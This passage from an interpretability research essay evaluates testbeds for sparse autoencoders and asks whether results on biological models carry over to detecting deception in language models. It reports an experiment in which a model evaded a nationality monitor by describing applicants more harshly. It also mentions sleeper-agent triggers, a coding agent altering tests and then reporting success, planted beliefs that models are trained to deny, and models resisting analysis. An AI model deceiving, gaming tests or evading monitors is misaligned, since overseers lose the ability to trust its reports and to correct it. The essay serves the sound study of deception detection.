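SCR and TPP failed badly. When the tests switched off 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, which would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. At SCR's standard setting, a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP's standard score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends avoiding both.

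The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 labelled datasets instead of the original 5, and its score varied by only about 0.2% between reruns. Even so, it separated similar SAEs poorly. When Chanin compared four variants that differed in one setting, only 7 of 34 scores distinguished them with confidence, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. A small improvement reported from a single training run may well be due to chance.

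The comparison with true features depends on SynthSAEBench, which Chanin also helped to design, and it is informative only to the extent that the benchmark's invented features resemble real ones. It couldn't cover RAVEL or automated interpretability, which need real language. The evidence from reruns and from training doesn't depend on SynthSAEBench.

Language models therefore have plenty of labels, and part of the problem has been that tests use too few of them or use them badly. Tests on biological models may have the same problem. Researchers could run a similar audit on matches to Swiss-Prot, starting by checking whether the number of matched concepts rises as an SAE trains and how much it varies between training runs.

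### Equations for a fluid

In physics, researchers know the laws that generate the data and can run as many simulations as their computing resources allow. *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) examines Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that predicts how fluids and similar systems change over time. The paper uses a simple case from the model's training data, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past one another and sometimes curl into vortices. The Navier–Stokes equations describe this flow.

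They trained an SAE with 22,528 features on one of the middle layers and looked for features related to enstrophy, which measures how much the fluid is spinning:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int_{\Omega} |\omega|^2\, dx$$

where ω is the local spin, or vorticity, and Ω is the region the fluid fills. For each feature, they compared its total activity with the enstrophy at each time step of one simulation. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, which was 0.30. Between 6% and 10% of all features exceeded it (the paper gives both figures), so correlation with enstrophy hardly narrowed the search.

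Shuffling probably makes the threshold too low. Enstrophy and many other properties of a flow change gradually, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a simulation will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Shuffling removes this drift. A fairer comparison would use the enstrophy of other simulations, which would preserve the drift.

Maps of where the features were active were also hard to interpret. Feature 8245 marked similar bands of fluid in two simulations at step 15, but the resemblance didn't last. The patterns of other features changed completely from one displayed step to the next. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no stable correspondence between features and familiar physical quantities.

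They can't tell whether this is due to Walrus or to their method. Walrus doesn't follow the equations perfectly (it adds too much fine detail to the flow), so a faithful description of the model might look odd to a physicist. They also studied a single layer, mainly through one physical quantity, and didn't intervene on the features. Their result is only weak evidence that such models are uninterpretable, and they cite a study of a weather model that did report interpretable physical features.

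The case shows that exact external truth can be hard to use. The equations determine the velocity and pressure at every point, but they don't list the concepts a model should have. Swiss-Prot is less complete and less exact, but it lists concepts like "zinc finger" that a researcher can compare with a feature directly.

### Comparing the testbeds

The table compares these testbeds with biology. "Chance of surprise" means the chance that a feature reveals a previously unknown fact about the world that others can verify.

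| Testbed | External truth | Internal truth | Realism | Chance of surprise | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological models | Many labels, with gaps, plus experiments | Only through interventions | High: large models, natural data | High | Does an interpretation correctly predict an experiment? |
| Board games | Complete and exact | Only through interventions | Fairly low: small models, closed worlds | Low for Othello, higher for superhuman chess models | How much of a fully known situation does a method recover? |
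| Invented activations | None | Complete | Low: no network | None | Does a method work when its own assumptions hold? |
| Sparse Transformer | Ordinary labels for simple stories | Exact for neurons, uncertain for concepts | Moderate: real text, tiny model | Low | Does a method find the parts that produce a layer's output? |
| Labelled text | Many labels, from exact (spelling) to debatable (sentiment) | Only through interventions | High: the models people most want to interpret | Low | Does a method isolate a concept that people already have? |
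| Supervised dictionaries | Exact for the chosen task | Approximate | High for the model, low for the task | Low | Does an SAE control a behaviour as well as vectors made from labels? |
| Fluid dynamics | Exact equations, but no list of concepts | Only through interventions | High: large model, simulated data | Moderate | Does a feature keep its meaning when conditions change? |

The claim that biology offers better ground truth is too broad. Board games have more complete labels, and only invented activations and models like the Sparse Transformer come with known units. Biology is strongest where a method has to make a claim about the world that nobody has checked yet, because an experiment can then decide. Kendiukhov's view that biological models are arguably the best real testbed is reasonable if that is the aim. It is much less convincing if the aim is to find out which type of SAE recovers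 a model's own variables. (Language models that researchers have trained to show a planted behaviour are a further option, and one closer to the concerns of safety.)

The testbeds also differ greatly in cost. Training an SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU, so it makes sense to start there and drop the methods that fail. The Sparse Transformer and board games could then rule out more methods before anyone pays for laboratory work.

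## Whether success on biology carries over to safety-relevant features

If the aim is to make language models safer, testing interpretability methods on biological models is only worthwhile when the results carry over. Ho's essay for Goodfire names scheming and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) among the problems that interpretability could help to catch. It also recommends scientific models as a testbed, but gives no evidence that success on them would help with scheming. "Carrying over" could mean at least three things, each harder to establish than the one before:

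- A method that recovers real structure in one kind of network will do so in another.
- A score based on biological labels ranks methods correctly for language models.
- People can trust a method that has proved itself on biology to detect something like deception.

### Recovering structure in another kind of network

So far, researchers have mostly applied methods from language models to biological ones. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained SAEs on ESM2-3B, a protein model with 3 billion parameters. ESMFold uses this model's activations to predict protein structure. When ESMFold received only the last layer's activations, its predictions for 17 proteins were off by 2.9 ångströms on average. The error was 3.2 ångströms with an SAE's reconstruction of that layer and 15.1 with no activations.

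Parsan and colleagues also found a feature that tracks how strongly residues repel water. Steering against it increased the predicted water-accessible surface of the protein myoglobin by 31.5%, the direction one would expect from the label. They concede that a simple probe might have done as well. Still, a method built for text works reasonably well on a network that was not trained on text.

ESM-2 is a transformer, like most language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have adapted several techniques to networks with other designs, with varying success. They consider it an open question which findings are specific to transformers. Transformers also differ from one another. Many recent language models send each word through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and some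 have 256 or more. Altering the activations in one layer can change which experts the later layers use, which makes the effect hard to interpret. ESM-2 and Geneformer have no experts, so even if a method passed every test on them, that wouldn't show whether it can handle this problem.

Even within biology, success on one model doesn't reliably carry over to another. SAE features matched many Swiss-Prot concepts in ESM-2, but Geneformer's features revealed almost nothing about which transcription factors control which genes. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that findings from toy models apply to real language models, because toy models don't process natural language. Biological models don't process it either, so the same doubt applies to them.

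Kendiukhov's post *Mechanistic Interpretability of Biological Foundation Models* offers a possible lesson for language models. It concerns activation patching, in which researchers change one component at a time, measure the effect on the output, and rank components by their individual effects. Suppose two attention heads do the same job and either is enough. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects is

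$$R = \Delta(\text{both}) - \big[\Delta(\text{first}) + \Delta(\text{second})\big] = 1 - (0 + 0) = 1$$

so a ranking by individual effects would put two important heads at the bottom. Averaging each head's contribution over both orders of removal (its Shapley value) gives each a fairer 0.5.

Kendiukhov found a gap larger than measurement noise could explain in 10 of 16 comparisons. The median lower bound on the gap was 0.725 of the total effect, and he could certify only a small fraction of the rankings between pairs of components as correct. He suspects that other transformers have the same problem, but says he hasn't demonstrated it in any language model.

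This may be a useful warning, but the measurement doesn't use biological labels, so researchers could run it directly on a language model. They also already knew that components can compensate for one another. The result suggests that biological models can reveal a method's flaws, but not that finding this flaw required biological ground truth.

Kendiukhov's reasons for working on biology are also in some tension. He worries that understanding general-purpose models could make them more capable, and he considers narrow biological models safer to study. But if the methods also work on language models, developing them on biological models carries some of the same risk.

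### Ranking the same methods on proteins and text

No published study seems to rank the same set of interpretability methods on both biological and language models. The closest are two separate studies that both include TopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

Parsan and colleagues scored the two types on 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, using InterPLM's rules. Each SAE had 20,480 features, with 100 active at a time.

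| Protein model | Type of SAE | Concepts matched | Matching pairs of feature and concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-8M | TopK | 95 | 844 |
| ESM2-8M | Matryoshka | 72 | 287 |
| ESM2-3B | TopK | 233 | 2,461 |
| ESM2-3B | Matryoshka | 233 | 2,677 |

The size of the protein model mattered far more than the type of SAE. The number of matched concepts therefore largely reflects the model, and is only useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same model. Training choices may matter too. Simon and Zou's SAEs covered 143 of 433 concepts in the same 8M model, more than either type in the table, with a dictionary half the size. The two studies used different lists of concepts, and Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot to choose their settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that a different random starting point could also change their results.

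In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tested seven types of SAE on language and found a clearer winner than the comparison on Swiss-Prot did, which ended in a tie on the larger protein model. At the usual levels of sparsity on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight measures and led by 30–40% on feature absorption and SCR, although they reconstructed the activations slightly less well than some others.

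Rankings may still carry over. Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on SCR and TPP, which Chanin later found unreliable. The tests also measured different things. Matching a feature to a Swiss-Prot concept is most like sparse probing with a single feature, and on that measure all the SAE types in SAEBench scored within a narrow range. The larger differences came from tests of whether a feature has gaps, or whether removing it affects other concepts. Someone would have to run tests like these on proteins to see whether Matryoshka SAEs do better there too.

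The two studies do agree that Matryoshka SAEs did relatively worse on small models. They fell behind TopK on ESM2-8M, and their advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think small language models represent the tested concepts too weakly, and something similar may be true of small protein models. But this pattern comes from only two models in each domain, and the language result depends on an unreliable measure.

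A biological score also can't predict a single ranking on language if language tests disagree with one another. Chanin compared the rankings that different measures gave to the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for four similar ones. A biological score therefore needs checking against a particular language test that measures something people care about.

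Evidence from image models is similar. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that structural measures of SAEs carry over from text to images, but researchers have to adapt the functional ones.

A fairly simple direct study would train SAEBench's seven types of SAE on ESM2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, with several random starts for each, and compare the two rankings. With only seven types, the rank correlation would need to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. If the study compared just two types, unrelated rankings would agree half the time. Karvonen and colleagues suggest extending SAEBench to biological models.

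### Why deception is hard to label

Even if the rankings agreed perfectly, their agreement would only cover properties that someone can label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that strategic deception isn't yet one of them. They define it as a system systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish something. Testing a detector requires clear examples of both deception and honesty, and they give three reasons why these are hard to get.

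Deceptive behaviour may be a habit instead of a strategy. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the lending decisions. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal something, or it might just have picked up a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the task is so narrow. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to change the situation, for example what the monitor can detect, and see whether the model's behaviour adapts.

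A model that says something false may be playing a role. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent with reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. This answer would count as dishonest on MASK, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often named an AI safety researcher.

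A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and Gemini then said it was Qwen. This looks like a lie about its own identity. But it was very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas after a MASK prompt it nearly always went back to being Gemini when told to stop role-playing. They think the prompt had genuinely changed Gemini's belief, which would make its answer false but honest. (By "belief" they mean something practical: a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour.)

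The external facts are clear in all three cases. The researchers know how they biased the loan data, the prompt describes the breach, and the model is Gemini. A database could show that the answers were false or misleading, but not that the model was trying to mislead anyone. Zinc binding is different because the label is a fact about the protein and is correct whatever ESM-2 represents. The label "deceptive" is a claim about the model's beliefs and aims, so it requires internal ground truth, which biology's databases and experiments can't supply, however complete they become.

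### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds. One is to detect known falsehoods, meaning statements that contradict what the model believes, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a detector for them would be useful. For many topics, an outside record shows which statements are false. But researchers would still need to know what the model believes when it makes the statement, and the Qwen example shows how easily they could get this wrong.

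Another option is to take labels from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues considered this approach sound for 2025 models. However, a detector developed on such examples might only recognise talk about deception. Any deception that the model doesn't put into words would be labelled honest, so catching it would count as a false positive.

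Studying agents at work lets researchers check what an agent says against what it does. If a coding agent alters a test to make it pass and then reports that the code works, researchers have more evidence than a conversation would provide. But realistic settings also allow more explanations for the behavior, and many of these cases may again be learned habits.

Researchers could also develop a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but point out that nobody can check whether it does without examples of strategic deception. Trusting a method because it worked on proteins relies on a similar hope, and proteins are much less like strategic deception than the simple cases are.

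### Language models with a planted behaviour

The most promising workaround is probably to train a language model to have a hidden behaviour and test whether a method can find it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a trigger phrase appeared. Barez and colleagues report that researchers could later detect this behaviour from the models' activations. The experimenters know a fact about the model itself, that the trigger sets off the behaviour, but they don't know how the model produces it. Smith and colleagues suspect that the behaviour may be a conditioned reflex, in which case finding it is little evidence that a method could detect a strategy.

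A more ambitious approach is to plant a belief. Researchers write many documents about a fictional world in which the belief is true, train the model on them, and then train it to deny the belief. Planting the belief sometimes fails, especially if it is implausible. Once the model has learned to deny the belief, researchers can no longer confirm it by asking. A partial solution is to choose beliefs that also affect the model's other answers. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may still adjust its advice to fit, even after learning not to reveal the belief, and this gives researchers some evidence that the belief is there.

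Planted behaviours can also be too easy to find. Narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations, even on the first few words of unrelated text. Comparing the activations before and after training can reveal what the training was about, and adding the difference to the model's activations can make it produce text similar to the training data. A method could do well by detecting these traces, which might be absent if the same behaviour had emerged during ordinary training.

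Despite these problems, planted behaviours are a better test than biology of whether a method can be trusted for safety work. They involve the kind of network that matters for safety, and the method has to reveal something about what the model tends to do. The one advantage of biological models is that features such as those for zinc fingers emerged in ordinary training rather than being planted. A method that succeeds on both has passed two quite different tests, though neither involves a model that developed deceptive aims by itself.

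### Other differences between proteins and chatbots

Biological models are not trained in a way that rewards misleading an examiner. ESM-2, for example, is trained to predict hidden residues, and concealing how it does so would not improve its predictions. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn to resist analysis, for example by spreading a computation over many components. A method could therefore work well on ESM-2 but fail on a language model in the cases where that model is concealing something.

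Researchers could imitate part of this problem by training ESM-2 to keep its predictions accurate while making zinc binding hard for a given SAE or probe to detect. They could then test whether other methods still find it, using Swiss-Prot annotations as ground truth. The concealment would come from the experimenters rather than the model's own aims, but the test would at least show which methods are easy to evade.

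Biological models and chatbots also differ in their inputs and training. Whether a residue binds zinc doesn't depend on the user, but a chatbot's apparent beliefs can change with the prompt. Chatbots also receive further training to follow instructions and act as assistants. A deception feature would have to respond to real attempts to mislead but not to fiction, role-play or honest mistakes. Barez and colleagues note that monitoring methods that work well on familiar inputs can degrade substantially on unfamiliar ones.

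Finally, deception may have no common mechanism inside a model. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program that often plays a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. The program may find each attack by searching through moves, without any internal variable for "discovered attack". Protein families are easier to detect because shared ancestry leaves common patterns in their sequences. Isomerases might be a closer biological parallel to deception. They share a type of reaction but no common mechanism, and the enzyme classifier mostly misplaced them when their subclass was new to it. If lies resemble isomerases in this way, a detector trained on some kinds of lie will often miss others, and success on protein families would be a misleading guide to how well it works.

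### How SAEs have done on safety tasks

Results from language models are discouraging for SAEs as detectors. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used SAE features to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes limited to a few SAE features, especially on types of prompt not in the training data. This task should be easier than detecting deception by a model, because people can usually label a user's intent by reading the request.

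Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) similarly found that SAE features gave no consistent advantage over standard probes across 113 labelled datasets, even when training data were scarce or the labels were noisy. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines outperform SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

InterPLM mainly compared SAE features with single neurons, and the features did much better. This result carries over to language models, where all the SAEs in SAEBench beat probes limited to a few individual neurons. But a monitor that uses SAE features has to compete with probes that can use all the activations. Lindsey and colleagues made that comparison for viral DNA in Evo 2, and a classifier trained on the activations did better than the prophage feature. The gap was small and involved only one feature, and the result came after those on language models. Still, it suggests that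 researchers could have predicted the language-model results from biological models if they had used probes on the full activations as the baseline.

Probes need labelled examples, which are missing for deception, whereas an SAE can suggest candidate features without them. But someone then has to decide whether a candidate responds to deception, to role-play or to talk about lying, and that requires the same labelled examples. SAEs may therefore be more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for detecting deception.

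A detector for rare events also has to be much more accurate than a feature needs to be to match a database concept. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and that a detector catches 99% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct and its F1 score would be about 0.02. InterPLM counts a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score is above 0.5, but its rules for recall are lenient and many of its concepts are far more common than deception is in this example.

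Work since 2025 hasn't settled whether interpretability makes models safer. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues described the assumption that it does as largely untested.

### When a failure on biology counts

Proponents can reply that biology could still help to weed out bad methods, even if success on it doesn't guarantee anything, because a method that fails where the answers are known deserves less trust where they are unknown.

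This is a good argument, and some invented numbers show when it holds. Suppose that 30% of new methods would work on language models, and that 90% of those would pass a biological test, compared with 60% of the rest. If a method passes, the chance that it works on language models rises from 30% to 39%. If it fails, the chance drops to 10%. Failing is more informative than passing here because the test is fairly easy.

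But a method can also fail because of the biological model or its labels. Suppose that one time in three, a problem with one of these makes every method fail. The pass rates then drop to 60% and 40%. Passing still raises the chance to 39%, but failing now lowers it only to 22%. This reply depends on the evidence from failures, which such problems weaken.

The asymmetry between success and failure doesn't always hold. If only 10% of the methods that don't work on language could pass the original test, passing would raise the chance that a method works on language to 79%. Demanding tests, such as predicting the results of new experiments, could therefore make success informative too. This applies to methods that recover structure in general. For deception, these rates are all hard to estimate because nobody can yet say which methods work.

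The failure of attention weights in Geneformer is ambiguous. Kendiukhov found that they added nothing to simple facts about genes when predicting the effects of silencing a gene. He asks whether he failed to extract the model's knowledge or the model never had it. He cites a comparison in which none of five single-cell models predicted the effects of perturbations better than simple linear formulas, and another in which the average of the training examples outperformed scGPT. However, Geneformer's developers reported that it had identified a transcription factor whose role laboratory work then supported. Kendiukhov leans towards the more pessimistic view that the model never had the knowledge. If Geneformer never learned which genes control which, a method that finds no such knowledge is giving the correct result.

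Researchers had already debated for years whether attention weights explain what a language model does, and many doubted it. The failure of attention weights on biology is consistent with those doubts, which mildly supports using biological models as a testbed. But this is only one case, and the evidence from language came first.

A method's failure on a biological model is more informative if researchers first rule out other explanations. They could choose a concept with reliable labels, such as zinc binding, and confirm that a probe can detect it in the activations and that changing its representation alters the model's predictions. If an SAE still has no feature for the concept, the SAE is at fault. Whether the failure would carry over to a language model depends on its cause. An SAE that misses a concept because it is rare will probably have the same problem with text, which is full of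 rare concepts. But if a method fails because proteins have an alphabet of only 20 letters, it may still work well on text.

Failures of this kind would be especially useful for judging claims that something is absent. Barez and colleagues point out that an SAE, or any other simplified stand-in for a model, may contain no sign of deception even though the model can deceive. Biological models could show how often a model uses a concept that its SAE lacks. In ESM2-3B, each type of SAE lacked a matching feature for 243 of the 476 concepts, though not always the same ones. Researchers could train a probe for each concept that an SAE missed and check whether the model uses the information. If the model used most of the missed concepts, the lack of a deception feature in a similar SAE would be very weak evidence that a language model is honest.
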